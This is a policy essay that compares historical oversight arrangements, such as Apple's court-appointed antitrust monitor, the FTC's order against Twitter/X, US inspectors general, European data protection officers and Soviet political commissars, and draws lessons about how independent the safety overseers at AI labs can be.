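| April 2014 | Brief interviews, mostly with lawyers, and draft policies | Interviews with most senior leaders, and Apple's procedures for investigating violations |
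| October 2014 | Enough staff and documents to begin his main assessment | The recording of the directors' training session |
| April 2015 | Interviews with every director and top executive | The results of Apple's antitrust risk assessment, access to live training, and blank staff appraisal forms |
| October 2015 | More interviews, including one with Cook, and 11 training sessions, in person or on video | The results of the risk assessment, and evidence of how Apple had used its new procedures |

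Apple refused some requests, saying they did not relate solely to antitrust compliance. For example, Bromwich asked how Apple handled other compliance investigations, because its new antitrust procedure was still untested. Without that information, he could say the procedure looked adequate on paper, but not whether it would work. An AI lab's monitor under the same limits could read the rules for dealing with a misbehaving agent, but could not find out what staff did the last time one misbehaved.

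Apple withheld the results of the risk assessment by claiming legal privilege, the right to keep lawyers' advice confidential. To avoid a stalemate, Bromwich agreed to accept a description of how Apple had carried out the assessment and changed the compliance programme. Apple later denied having offered specifics about the changes. Cote could have ruled on disputes like this, and Bromwich suggested that Apple show her the assessment privately. But an overseer with a fixed term loses time by going to court, and so has a reason to settle for less than the order allows.

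Some of the refusals hurt Apple itself. It resisted basic questions about how it had handled antitrust issues when it developed Apple Music, although Bromwich eventually learned that it had handled them well. Bromwich (2015), in *Fourth Report of the External Compliance Monitor*, called Apple "its own worst enemy". The directors he interviewed at the end knew he was having trouble getting information, but apparently did not think it was their responsibility to fix the problem.

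Cote's order also created an overseer who would remain after Bromwich left. Apple had to appoint an outsider as antitrust compliance officer, reporting to the board's audit committee. The officer, Deena Said, sent the committee quarterly reports and spoke to its chair at least monthly, but her manager was Apple's chief compliance officer. Bromwich recommended that a member of the committee evaluate her performance and that Apple consider letting the committee set her pay. Apple objected, and agreed only to consult the chair. Said could therefore report directly to the board, but management still controlled her evaluation and pay, even though a court had created her post. Bromwich praised her work but had seen no sign that anyone had really tested her authority.

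The compliance programme nevertheless improved a great deal. Apple had no formal antitrust procedures when Bromwich arrived. By October 2015 it had procedures he considered adequate on paper, better training, and executives who paid more attention to antitrust risk. He was partly judging the results of his own advice, but his many complaints about Apple make his praise more believable. Neither Apple nor the government asked to extend his term. Cote (2015), in *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, let it expire, noting that Apple had carried out the vast majority of his recommendations. Bromwich got Apple to change its rules despite two years of resistance, but the limits on his job kept him from checking whether the rules changed its conduct.

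### The order Musk inherited

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is now investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, first put Twitter under an order in 2011, after hackers got into its internal systems. Twitter later disclosed that between 2013 and 2019 it had let advertisers target users through the phone numbers and email addresses those users had supplied to secure their accounts, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk tries again to escape FTC audits of X data handling* (2026). In May 2022 the company paid a $150 million penalty for violating the 2011 order, Fortune (2023) reports, and accepted a stricter one.

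The new order required Twitter to have a privacy and security programme, with qualified employees responsible for it. An independent firm had to assess the programme regularly, and the FTC could demand documents to check compliance. Within a year of Musk's purchase of Twitter, the employees, the firm and the FTC were all in difficulty.

By 10 November 2022, two weeks after Musk took over Twitter, chief privacy officer Damien Kieran, chief information security officer Lea Kissner and chief compliance officer Marianne Fogarty had all resigned. The FTC's order still required Twitter to run its privacy and security programme, but it could not make experienced people stay and did not stop Musk from replacing whoever was in charge. The FTC could have asked for more, since its 2019 order against Facebook let only an independent committee of directors remove the company's privacy compliance officers.

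### The employees who limited access to user data

In December 2022 Musk let several outside writers examine internal records about Twitter's past decisions on what users could post. They published their findings as the "Twitter Files". The FTC wanted to know whether the writers could also see users' private information.

FTC chair Lina Khan told House Republicans in a February 2024 letter that the agency had found a plan to give an outsider "elevated privileges" beyond those of an average employee, according to the extract in Techdirt's *FTC Reveals That Twitter's Old Security Team Prevented Elon From Violating FTC*. Longtime security employees intervened because they worried that this would expose users' information and violate the order. The writers never got direct access to Twitter's systems, and other employees looked things up for them instead. Khan concluded that Musk had directed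 staff to do things that would have violated the order, as MediaPost's *Twitter Staff Defied Musk To Protect Users' Privacy, FTC Says* reports.

Khan had a reason to present the investigation as necessary, since she was defending it in a letter to people who had attacked it. But she also cleared Twitter of a violation in this episode, which an agency intent only on punishing Musk would have had little reason to do.

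The employees had no special reporting line or protection against dismissal, and Musk had just laid off about half the company. The order gave them a legal reason to refuse, and they could present their refusal as a way to keep the company out of trouble. They also found a workaround that gave the writers much of what they wanted. Refusing would have been harder if Musk had wanted something no safe workaround could provide, such as releasing a product on a certain date.

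The employees also could not count on the FTC to step in quickly. Khan's letter came about 14 months after the events, and the wider investigation was still open, according to Bloomberg News' *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024). If the security team had left with the three officers, the FTC would probably have learned of a violation only after outsiders had seen the data.

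The FTC also drew criticism for demanding that Twitter identify every journalist to whom it had given access to internal communications or files. A letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee asked the agency to justify this demand. The FTC needed to know who might have seen private data, but a government list of reporters is worrying in itself. The agency could have asked only for the names of people with access to users' information, which would have served the purpose with less risk to the press.

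### The claim that the FTC pressed Ernst & Young

Twitter's outside assessor was the accounting firm Ernst & Young. In July 2023 the company, by then called X Corp., asked a federal court to end or change the order and to block the FTC from questioning Musk under oath. The company said the FTC had sent 16 demand letters since Musk's takeover and had pressed Ernst & Young to find violations.

The main evidence was sworn testimony from an Ernst & Young accountant with nearly 30 years' experience. He said he "felt as if the FTC was trying to influence the outcome" before the assessment had begun, according to *Biden's FTC Punished Twitter for Seceding from the Censorship Complex* (2023), an article in the conservative magazine The Federalist that sided with Musk. His impression deserves some weight because he was testifying under oath about a powerful regulator, but it does not show that the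 FTC demanded a particular conclusion. An agency could reasonably press an assessor to be thorough when the officers responsible for privacy, security and compliance had just resigned.

Magistrate judge Thomas Hixson rejected X's requests in November 2023. He ruled that he had no power to release the company from the FTC's order, and he refused to spare Musk from questioning, Insurance Journal (2023) reports. He did not decide whether the FTC had improperly pressured the assessor.

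The claim suggests that the auditors AI labs are now hiring could be independent of the company and still feel pressure from the regulator that reads their reports. If the regulator and the assessor kept a written record of their discussions about scope and findings, a judge could later see who had asked for what. X also had a harder time getting a hearing than Apple, which could take complaints about its monitor to the judge who had appointed him.

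### X's attempt to end the order

In May 2026 X asked the FTC itself to cancel the order or let it expire at the end of the year. According to the FTC (2026), X argued that everyone responsible for the old failures had left, that it had since built a world-class privacy programme, and that the order cost it millions of dollars for no good purpose. Musk did not commit the violations that led to the order, but if a change of owner were enough to end an order, a company could escape oversight by being sold. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) similarly objected to the idea that renaming Twitter had freed it from its obligations.

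MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026) reports that twelve states led by Iowa supported X's petition to end the order, and privacy groups opposed it. The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) warned that ending the order would look like a political favour to a company connected to the Trump administration. That risk is greater with an agency than with a court. Cote had a lifetime appointment, while the FTC's leadership changes with the presidency, and the commissioners who imposed Twitter's order in 2022 no longer run the agency.

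The FTC was still considering the petition in July, according to *US FTC fields ideologically charged comments for X privacy petition* (Swift, 2026), and no decision appears to have become public since. The privacy group EPIC notes that X's obligations are due to last until 2042. If the FTC grants even the milder of X's two requests, those obligations will end more than 15 years early.

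## Inspectors general and data protection officers

The orders against Apple and Twitter each applied to one company for a limited time. More permanent, general laws require American government departments to have inspectors general and many European organisations to have data protection officers. These laws also restrict how leaders may treat these overseers. The American law restricts dismissals, but in January 2025 President Trump removed 17 inspectors general in one night. A judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate any of them.

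### Reporting to a department head and to Congress

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, after finding widespread mismanagement at the federal health department and weaknesses in its internal auditing. Seventy inspectors general now work across the federal government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). They audit programmes, investigate misconduct, hire their own staff and can subpoena documents. Department heads generally cannot stop their investigations, although some can for national security reasons.

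An inspector general reports to both the department head and Congress. Every six months the inspector general sends the head a report on the office's work, and the head has 30 days to pass it to Congress. The head may add comments but may not change the text. If the inspector general reports an especially serious problem, the head has seven days to forward that report.

Departmental inspectors general also have some protection for their budgets. The president must show Congress how much each one requested and how much the president proposes to give. Congress then puts the money in a separate account, which makes it hard for the department to spend it on something else. At an AI lab, a chief executive who cuts the safety team's budget usually has no duty to show the board what the team requested.

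The rules on removal vary a great deal:

| Inspector general of | Who can remove them | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A Cabinet department or large agency | The president | 30 days' notice to Congress, with reasons |
| A smaller agency led by a board | The board | Written agreement of two-thirds of its members |
| The Postal Service | The postal governors and regulators | Written agreement of seven of the nine governors and three regulators, and only for cause |
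| The Capitol Police | The Capitol Police Board | A unanimous vote |

The inspectors general of the largest departments are among the least protected. The president can dismiss them for almost any reason after giving Congress 30 days' notice and an explanation. During that time, Congress can object and the inspector general can finish a report, but neither can prevent the removal. In 2022 Congress began requiring the president to give a "substantive rationale" and restricted putting inspectors general on leave.

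### The records the FBI withheld

The 1978 Act entitled inspectors general to all of their department's records. In 2010 FBI lawyers concluded that this right was limited by laws restricting who may see grand jury evidence, wiretapped conversations and consumer credit reports. The FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, began withholding such material from the department's inspector general. It also searched other files for protected material before handing them over, which delayed reviews of the FBI.

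The attorney general or the deputy could release the records if they decided that a particular review would help them do their own jobs. They gave permission when asked, but Michael Horowitz, who became inspector general in 2012, objected that he should not need permission from people he was supposed to oversee. In August 2014, 47 inspectors general signed a letter to Congress about access problems at the Justice Department and two other agencies. Congress then barred the department from spending money to deny Horowitz records, but the FBI kept withholding some.

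In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, partly sided with the FBI. It concluded that the department could give Horowitz the protected records for most but not all of his investigations. In its view, Congress had not made clear that the general right to "all records" overrode the specific limits in the other laws. That reading of the statutes was defensible, but the office's lawyers worked for the department Horowitz was investigating, and in practice he could appeal only to Congress.

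Congress responded in December 2016 with the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which gave inspectors general access to records regardless of other laws, unless a statute expressly limits their access. The dispute over access had lasted about six years, longer than the one over Order 140.1 at the nuclear weapons sites.

The 2016 Act removed the FBI's legal argument for withholding records, but a department can still refuse access without a good legal argument. *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes a March 2026 letter to Congress in which Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general for the Department of Homeland Security, said the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. It had revoked or denied access to at least eight databases, and one refusal was holding up a criminal investigation with national security implications.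 NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* reports that the department had also delayed or denied more than 20 of the office's requests over six months in 2025, sometimes citing "management preference".

Cuffari was one of the few departmental inspectors general whom Trump had kept, but he still could not get the records. An inspector general who is refused records can complain to the department head and to Congress, but the head may be responsible for the refusal, and Congress may not act.

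### The removals of January 2025

Late on Friday 24 January 2025, the White House personnel office dismissed inspectors general with immediate effect in identical two-sentence emails, giving "changing priorities" as the reason. Their departments then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Trump had not notified Congress. Pasternak counts 17 dismissals that night and at least four more by March 2026. Presidents Obama and Biden each removed one inspector general.

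Eight of the 17 fired inspectors general sued in February. The government's lawyers argued that notice was not a condition of removal because Congress had put the notice requirement in a separate sentence from the president's removal power. *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*, an Associated Press story carried by AM 920 The Answer, quotes the argument.

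Judge Ana Reyes rejected that reading in September 2025 and found it obvious that Trump had violated the Act. But she declined to reinstate the eight, because courts normally order reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot later compensate for. She reasoned that if she reinstated them, Trump could notify Congress and lawfully remove them 30 days later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm".

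The statute guaranteed the inspectors general so little time in office that violating it did not harm them enough to justify reinstating them. The public may have been harmed more, since 30 days' warning would have let Congress question the removals before they happened. The ruling also did not deter the White House. In October 2025, Trump dismissed the inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, again without proper notice or reasons, according to Pasternak.

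Reyes did not decide whether the eight were owed back pay. Law & Crime reports that she paused the case to wait for a Supreme Court decision on the president's removal powers, and that she had described the precedents limiting those powers as "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice". As of late July 2026, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* shows no appeal against her refusal to reinstate the eight. By then the two sides were preparing to ask her for a final judgment.

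### What the Supreme Court decided about removal

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to strike down the rule that a president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause, overruling a 1935 precedent. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss officials who exercise it. On the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protections against removal because of that institution's distinct history.

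The ruling did not directly change the position of departmental inspectors general, whom the president could already remove without cause. But it makes the most obvious way to protect them legally risky, because a court might also strike down a law that let the president remove them only for serious misconduct. The justices did not define the limits of executive power, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that they also left open how far the ruling applies to lower-ranking officials appointed by agency heads. Agency heads appoint about half of all inspectors general.

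A November 2026 court decision shows that a stronger removal rule can still work for some officials. Congress had given a separate board the final say over hiring and firing the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. Leaders of its parent agency tried to dismiss the director, Michael Abramowitz, without the board's approval. In *Abramowitz v. Lake* (Pillard, 2026), a federal appeals court found the rule constitutional and upheld an order forbidding his removal without that approval.

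Abramowitz runs a news service and does not oversee a department, so the decision does not settle what Congress could do for inspectors general. The difference in remedy is still relevant, because his employers could not remove him by waiting 30 days. They needed the consent of people outside their control.

The constitutional problem would not arise in the same form for an AI lab's own safety staff. They are private employees and exercise no presidential power, so Congress could require an outside body to approve their dismissal without limiting the president's authority. But government staff placed in a lab would be federal officials or employees, and a president who sided with the lab might be able to remove them or their superiors.

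### Acting and politically connected replacements

In 2020 Trump temporarily filled two vacant inspector general posts with people who kept other jobs in the departments they were supposed to oversee. Stephen Akard became acting inspector general at the State Department while heading its office for foreign missions. Howard Elliott became acting inspector general at the Transportation Department while running its pipeline regulator. Both would have had to investigate colleagues or superiors, and the inspector general's office was responsible for auditing the agency Elliott ran.

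In 2022 Congress limited acting appointments to people from the inspector general community, so an outsider from another part of the department can no longer simply take over. But an acting inspector general still has little job security. René Rocque, the Education Department's acting inspector general, told House committees on 23 May 2025 that the department was unreasonably denying and delaying access to documents and staff. Trump replaced her on 4 June. Government Executive's *2 independent watchdogs quietly replaced by Trump* (2025) reports that he also removed the Commerce Department's acting inspector general from that position for a second time.

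In November 2025 Trump removed Joe Allen, the acting inspector general at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as Allen was preparing to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating. The timing does not prove why Trump removed either Rocque or Allen, but their successors could reasonably conclude that reporting to Congress would put their jobs at risk.

The 2022 rules do not stop a president from nominating a political ally as the permanent inspector general. Pasternak cites a count showing that six of the eight inspectors general Trump had appointed by January 2026 had held political or policy posts in his administrations. At least three had worked for the head of the agency they now oversaw. An inspector general can withdraw from cases involving a former boss, but the investigators still work for that inspector general. Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump dismissed from the Interior Department,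 told Government Executive (2026) that it was "totally untenable" to expect staff to pursue a case that could harm their supervisor.

The most detailed example is from the Department of Veterans Affairs. Cheryl Mason was an adviser to the department's secretary, Doug Collins, until she became its inspector general in August 2025. NOTUS reports that she stopped issuing early public alerts about urgent problems after the secretary's office complained that they distracted senior staff. She also cut sections on the loss of primary care doctors from at least one report, and ended her office's practice of offering to brief congressional committees before publishing important findings.

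Mason confirmed that she had ended the alerts and advance briefings. She said the alerts were burdensome and had little effect, and that the deleted sections were outside the report's scope. She also said she passed on the secretary's concerns but made the final decisions herself. Each change might be defensible on its own, but together they gave Congress and the public less information, and the secretary did not have to use any legal power to bring them about. The Act protects the inspector general's right to publish, but it does little to protect an auditor whose inspector general deletes a finding.

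Not every appointment fits this pattern. Government Executive (2026) reported that by May 2026 Trump's latest nominees generally had experience in an inspector general's office. One of them, Don Berthiaume, was a career employee nominated to lead the Justice Department's office.

### Fewer audits and investigations

The offices have issued fewer reports on average since the removals. In the six months to March 2026, the average office in a Cabinet department issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than its 2020–2024 average, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). The Education Department's office issued 66% fewer audit reports, while the offices in two departments issued more.

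These figures count reports without measuring their importance, and a 43-day government shutdown interrupted work during the period, but staff losses probably explain a good deal of the decline. By the end of May, the average office had 19% fewer employees than in December 2024. The three offices that had lost the largest share of their staff, at the Treasury, Education and Housing departments, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, each more than 50%.

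Congress had not cut the offices' funding on average. But the Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* points out that the administration can shrink an office by offering staff money to leave or by not filling vacancies. A protected budget therefore does not help much if someone else can control hiring.

The effect of removing the inspectors general themselves is harder to isolate, because Trump dismissed 11 of the 13 in Cabinet departments, leaving almost no undisturbed offices to compare. Employees told NOTUS that colleagues were avoiding risky subjects out of fear. Their accounts suggest that the output figures understate the damage, since a report is still included in the total if its most awkward finding has been removed.

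### Data protection officers in European organisations

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a data protection officer at public bodies and at companies whose main business involves monitoring people or processing sensitive data, such as health records, on a large scale. The officer may be an employee or an outside contractor. They advise on the law, check that the organisation follows it, and deal with the regulator, known as the data protection authority.

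Article 38 sets out the officer's position:

- The organisation must involve the officer in good time in all questions about personal data, and provide the necessary resources and access.
- Nobody may give the officer instructions about how to carry out the role.
- The organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job.
- The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.
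- The officer may have other duties only if they do not create a conflict of interest.

The ban on penalties goes further than the American ban on interfering with Boeing's certification staff, which mainly covers threats, harassment and conflicting duties. Under official European guidance, a delayed promotion or a lost benefit counts as a penalty if it results from the officer's work. An organisation that violates Article 38 can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

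The data protection officer's powers are more modest. Management can reject the officer's advice, and the officer cannot stop a project. The officer reports to the organisation's own leaders but may also consult the regulator. If the chief executive is the source of the problem, the officer's best protection may be the regulator, which can investigate and has its own powers.

### Dismissal and conflicts of interest in two German cases

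Article 38 forbids employers from dismissing a data protection officer for doing the job, but an employer can claim another reason. *Leistritz* (2022), a case at the EU Court of Justice, concerned a German company that had appointed a data protection officer in February 2018 and dismissed the officer that July. The company said it was reorganising and would outsource its legal and data protection work.

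If German law requires a company to appoint a data protection officer, the company may dismiss that officer only for a cause serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. This limit applies even when the reason for dismissal has nothing to do with data protection. The German courts found that a reorganisation was not serious enough. The EU judges allowed Germany to be stricter than the GDPR as long as its rule did not undermine the GDPR, for example by keeping an unqualified officer in post. Germany's highest labour court then confirmed that the dismissal was void.

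Under the German rule, a data protection officer does not have to prove a hidden motive, which is the hardest part of a whistleblower claim for an AI lab's employees. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to show a court that Korbak, Balesni and Wang had each committed a serious breach. If OpenAI had failed, the researchers could have kept their jobs without proving retaliation.

In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), a company's data protection officer also chaired its works council, the body that represents a German company's employees. The company removed him from the officer role at the request of a regional data protection authority, which saw a conflict between the two positions. The EU's Court of Justice held that a conflict exists if an officer's other work involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, and that national courts must examine the actual duties in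 each case. In June 2023 Germany's highest labour court found the two roles incompatible and upheld the removal.

The test prevents people from checking their own decisions. An AI lab's safety officer would fail a similar test if they also decided how to train the models. Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic made its Responsible Scaling Officer while he was chief science officer, would probably have struggled to pass it.

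In 2022 Berlin's data protection authority announced a €525,000 fine against a retail group's subsidiary over a conflict of interest. The subsidiary's data protection officer was also managing director of two companies that processed data for it, so he was supervising work he ran himself.

### How the role works in practice

In 2023, 25 European data protection authorities surveyed organisations and their data protection officers about the officers' role and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the authorities together, published the results in January 2024. Most officers said they had the skills and information they needed, and most reported that nobody instructed them on how to do their work. Organisations generally consulted them and followed their advice.

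The authorities also found recurring problems. Some organisations had not appointed a legally required officer. Some officers lacked the time, staff or money to do the job properly, and some had other duties that conflicted with it. Others did not report directly to top management, although Article 38 requires it. The Board called for more guidance and enforcement.

The favourable answers may be too positive, because many respondents were describing their own compliance to the authorities that enforce the law, and an officer under pressure may be reluctant to say so in a survey. The reports of shortages and missing reporting lines are more convincing, because organisations had little reason to invent such problems.

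The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would loosen the GDPR's rules on reporting data breaches, among other changes, but leave its articles on data protection officers unchanged. Britain kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, but an earlier government introduced a bill that would have replaced the officer with a "senior responsible individual" drawn from senior management. This would have given the role more authority inside the organisation but made one senior manager responsible for checking the others. The bill lapsed before the 2024 election, and the data law that Parliament passed in 2025 kept the data protection officer.

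## Political officers in the Red Army and Party committees in Chinese firms

Political officers in the Soviet Red Army had stronger backing than data protection officers, who can at best call in a regulator when their advice is ignored. The ruling Communist Party backed the political officers, and at times a commander's order had no force until the political officer signed it. Yet the political scientist Timothy Colton concluded that these officers mostly became the commanders' allies. Many private companies in China also contain Communist Party organisations that answer to higher Party bodies, but the company's owner is sometimes also its Party secretary.

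### Who had to sign an order

In 1918 the Red Army needed experienced commanders, and most of those available had served the tsar. *An Outline of Soviet Military Law* describes the political commissar as a compromise that gave the government ideological control inside the army while letting it use the old officers' experience. Commissars had to countersign all military orders. *The Zampolit, the Commander and Unity of Command* (Connolly, 1981) explains that they could also cancel an order, or arrest a commander for acts they considered counter-revolutionary.

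Soviet leaders changed the rule five times in the next 24 years.

| Date | Who commanded | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | Commander and commissar together | The government did not trust former imperial officers |
| 1925 | The commander alone, in units the Party considered reliable, and in all units by 1931 | Many more commanders had joined the Party |
| 1937 | Commander and commissar together | Stalin was purging the officer corps |
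| 1940 | The commander alone | The war with Finland had exposed poor leadership |
| July 1941 | Commander and commissar together | Germany had invaded, and Soviet leaders feared disloyalty as the army retreated |
| October 1942 | The commander alone | Leaders had more trust in officers who had survived the first year of war |

Each return to dual command added a second signature, and possibly an argument, before troops could move. Nobody appears to have measured the delay, but it must have mattered most in a fast retreat like that of 1941. Dual command could also slow a commander down before there was an order to sign, because one who feared arrest had good reason to ask for instructions instead of acting on his own judgement.

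Mikhail Frunze, who ran the army after Leon Trotsky, introduced the 1925 reform gradually. By then well over three-quarters of corps commanders were Party members. The political assistants who replaced the commissars countersigned only orders on Party matters, so they kept a form of stop authority but not over tactics, which the commander usually understood better.

The commissars who returned in 1937 looked for officers who lacked enthusiasm for the Party, and most commanders feared them. Stalin took the commissars out of combat units in 1940, then had to bring them back within a year. When he abolished the post on 9 October 1942, the public explanation, given in the army newspaper *Red Star*, was that the army's officers were well trained and utterly devoted to the Party. The need for quick decisions during the battle of Stalingrad was probably another reason.

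According to RAND's *Political controls in the Red Army; professional autonomy versus political integration* (1966), Party leaders knew that political controls harmed morale and efficiency, but accepted the harm to maintain control. They were most willing to do so when they doubted the army's loyalty.

After 1942 the political officer became the commander's deputy, known as a *zampolit*, but kept a reporting line to the Party through the Main Political Directorate, which had the status of a department of the Party's Central Committee. The CIA's *Political Control of the Soviet Armed Forces* (1980) describes a more flexible arrangement at higher headquarters, where a council that included the commander, the political chief and a civilian Party secretary discussed important decisions. A member who disagreed could report this to the next level up, whose own council would consider the matter.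 The commander still signed and issued the orders. Members could therefore escalate a concern, but apparently no single member had a veto.

### The dispute between Kolkowicz and Colton

RAND Corporation researcher Roman Kolkowicz saw the Party and the army as institutions in lasting conflict. In *The Soviet Army and the Communist Party* (1966), he argued that the Party had dominated the army under Stalin through an elaborate system of control and indoctrination. After Stalin's death, a power struggle weakened the controls, and increasingly complex weapons made expert officers harder to replace.

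Kolkowicz drew on Soviet newspapers and journals, changes in relations between Party and army since 1918, and individual cases. *A General and the Apparatchiks* (Kolkowicz, 1966) retells the story of Major General Rogatiuk, whose professional and private conduct had brought him into conflict with the Party. The Party tried him for "uncommunist" behaviour in a ritual meant to humiliate him, and the story appeared in the Soviet Union as a warning to other officers. The warning suggests that the Party expected more such conflicts, but one case cannot show how common they were.

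A better-known conflict involved Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, who wanted to get rid of "meddling" political officers in the mid-1950s. The Party removed him in 1957. This supports Kolkowicz's view of relations at the top, but it is little evidence of how political officers and commanders got on in distant garrisons.

In *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority*, Colton (1979) surveyed the available military press and the memoirs of Second World War commanders. He found that political officers worked as "allies rather than adversaries" of the commanders. They mostly shared the commanders' interests and helped them conceal local failings from their superiors. He also found that the Party's organs in the army had few of the features of an effective control system. These findings challenged the idea that political officers were mainly there to control commanders.

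Colton also pointed out, as Perlmutter and LeoGrande note in *The Party in Uniform* (1982), that Stalin's purge struck both political officers and commanders. Stalin would have had a reason to spare the political officers if he had considered them reliable watchdogs. But the purge also destroyed many entirely loyal people, so it is better evidence of whom Stalin suspected than of whom the political officers had sided with.

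Both scholars had to rely heavily on publications the regime controlled. Connolly read *Red Star* stories from around 1980 in which political officers and commanders argued over training time, discipline and insubordination. The stories nearly always ended in uplifting agreement. Memoir writers had their own reasons to be polite about the Party. A failing that two officers hid together would be unlikely to appear in either kind of source, so Colton's evidence cannot show how often officers hid failings.

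The Party's own complaints offer some support. A 1976 decree warned against manipulating the admission of candidate members to improve the figures sent to higher levels, and the CIA reports that the army's Party organisations and political organs got the blame. This shows that political officers sent up flattering reports about Party membership, which was their own responsibility, but not that they covered up commanders' mistakes.

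Other scholars found the choice between conflict and alliance too simple. William Odom criticised Kolkowicz for assuming that military professionalism could grow only at the expense of political control. He saw the army as an arm of the Party and thought the same disagreements divided both. Herspring (1999), in *Samuel Huntington and Communist Civil-Military Relations*, concluded that political control was strict in the early 1920s, but that relations became more cooperative as officers adopted the regime's values. Perlmutter and LeoGrande argued that the rival theories described different parts of the relationship. That seems the best reading, because marshals could fight Party leaders over budgets while commanders and political officers far below them protected each other.

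### Why cooperation paid

The political officer's assessment went into the commander's fitness report, so a bad assessment could end the commander's hopes of promotion. But the political officer was also the commander's subordinate and needed the commander's cooperation to do the job well and advance. The CIA concluded that both avoided quarrels that could damage their careers.

The commander and the political officer shared responsibility for the unit's results. The political officer organised political training and reinforced discipline, while the commander was accountable for whether the training and discipline worked. Political officers also ran contests between units, known as socialist competition, and a poor result reflected badly on both the commander and the political officer.

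Suppose soldiers in a regiment are often drunk on duty. If the political officer reports this, his superiors will ask the commander why he has lost control and the political officer why his work on discipline has failed. The commander may then give the political officer less time for political training, which will make his next results worse. If they deal with the drinking quietly and report good progress, both may be promoted, so they have a reason to cover up the problem even without friendship or bribery.

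The CIA thought open conflict was less likely at higher levels, where both officers had more to lose. Concern for their careers could explain this, but officers who quarrelled may also have been less likely to reach those levels.

Rotating political officers regularly would have weakened friendships, but each newcomer would have faced the same incentives. A second source of information was probably more useful to the Party. Departments of the KGB, the security service, also monitored political reliability in the armed forces and reported separately, so a political officer who hid something from the Party had to consider that the KGB might report it anyway.

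An AI lab could create the same problem by giving both engineers and safety staff bigger bonuses in years with few recorded incidents. Both groups would then gain from calling a serious incident a minor one. An outside assessor would have a similar incentive if their employer treated a clean record at the lab as proof of good work. But if assessors were paid for the problems they found, they might exaggerate trivial ones.

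### Party organisations in Chinese private companies

China's Company Law provides for Communist Party organisations in companies, including private ones, and requires companies to give them the conditions they need to operate. The Party's constitution calls for an organisation in any workplace with at least three full members. Members elect a secretary, whom a higher Party body must approve. The organisation must follow decisions from higher Party bodies, often a committee for the local district or industry, so its reporting line does not depend on the company's shareholders.

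Party organisations have much less power in private companies than in state-owned ones. Zeng's *Corporate Governance in China* describes them dominating major decisions in state-owned companies. In private companies, their duties under the Party constitution are to carry out Party policy, guide and supervise the company in obeying the law, and promote its healthy development. The last duty gives them a stake in the company's success from the start, whereas Soviet political officers usually had to develop an interest in their unit's success on the job.

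The share of private Chinese companies with Party branches rose from 27% in 2002 to 48% in 2018, according to a nationwide survey cited by the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone. Companies whose owners were Party members or political delegates were more likely to have a branch. Many owners may therefore have welcomed one, perhaps because it gave them better access to officials.

President Xi Jinping wants more and stronger Party organisations so that private companies follow central priorities, according to MacroPolo's *Party Committees in the Private Sector*. A Swedish study, *The Chinese Communist Party’s increasing influence over businesses*, found that rule changes first aimed at state-owned companies have increasingly affected private ones over the past 15 years. An owner who set up a Party branch for its connections may later find that the branch has more say than expected.

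There are few reliable national figures on how often the secretary is the owner or a senior manager, partly because useful data about secretaries are hard to collect. The practice is common enough for researchers to compare companies with and without an owner-secretary. Using a nationwide survey of private companies, they found that companies where local Party committees were involved invested significantly more in protecting the environment. The difference was larger where environmental regulation was weak, where the founding family owned less of the company, and where the owner was also Party secretary.

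An owner who is also the secretary has nobody in the company to oppose, but can approve the spending and may hope to please officials by doing so. This could explain that last result. Alternatively, owners who were already trying to please officials may have been more likely both to become secretary and to spend on the environment. The survey cannot fully separate these explanations.

Another survey of private companies found that those with Party branches were more likely to sign labour contracts and offer stable jobs, especially if they also had a trade union. Party organisations can therefore be associated with better conduct, at least where the Party wants it and the owner can afford it. Neither result shows that a branch reports an owner's wrongdoing. An owner who is also the branch secretary is well placed to bring the Party's wishes into the company, but has little reason to report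 bad news about it to the Party.

A managerial argument for combining the posts is that, with one person in charge, employees do not receive conflicting instructions and information passes easily between the Party organisation and the business. Soviet leaders made much the same argument for single command. It is a reasonable argument for getting decisions carried out, but it does not help if the aim is to have someone question them.

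### Loyalty and safety

The comparison with AI labs has limits, because these overseers' main task was to secure obedience to a ruling party. Engineers can test some safety claims, for example by checking the logs when an assessor says a monitor was off for a weekend. A Soviet officer whose commissar called him disloyal had no comparable way to disprove the charge.

The penalties were different too. During the purge, an honest report could get someone imprisoned or executed, so a political officer who kept quiet about a commander's mistake might have been protecting him from a grossly unjust punishment. Employees at AI labs face nothing like that. They may still hide problems to protect a launch or their shares, but the Soviet record probably overstates how strongly fear would push them to do it.

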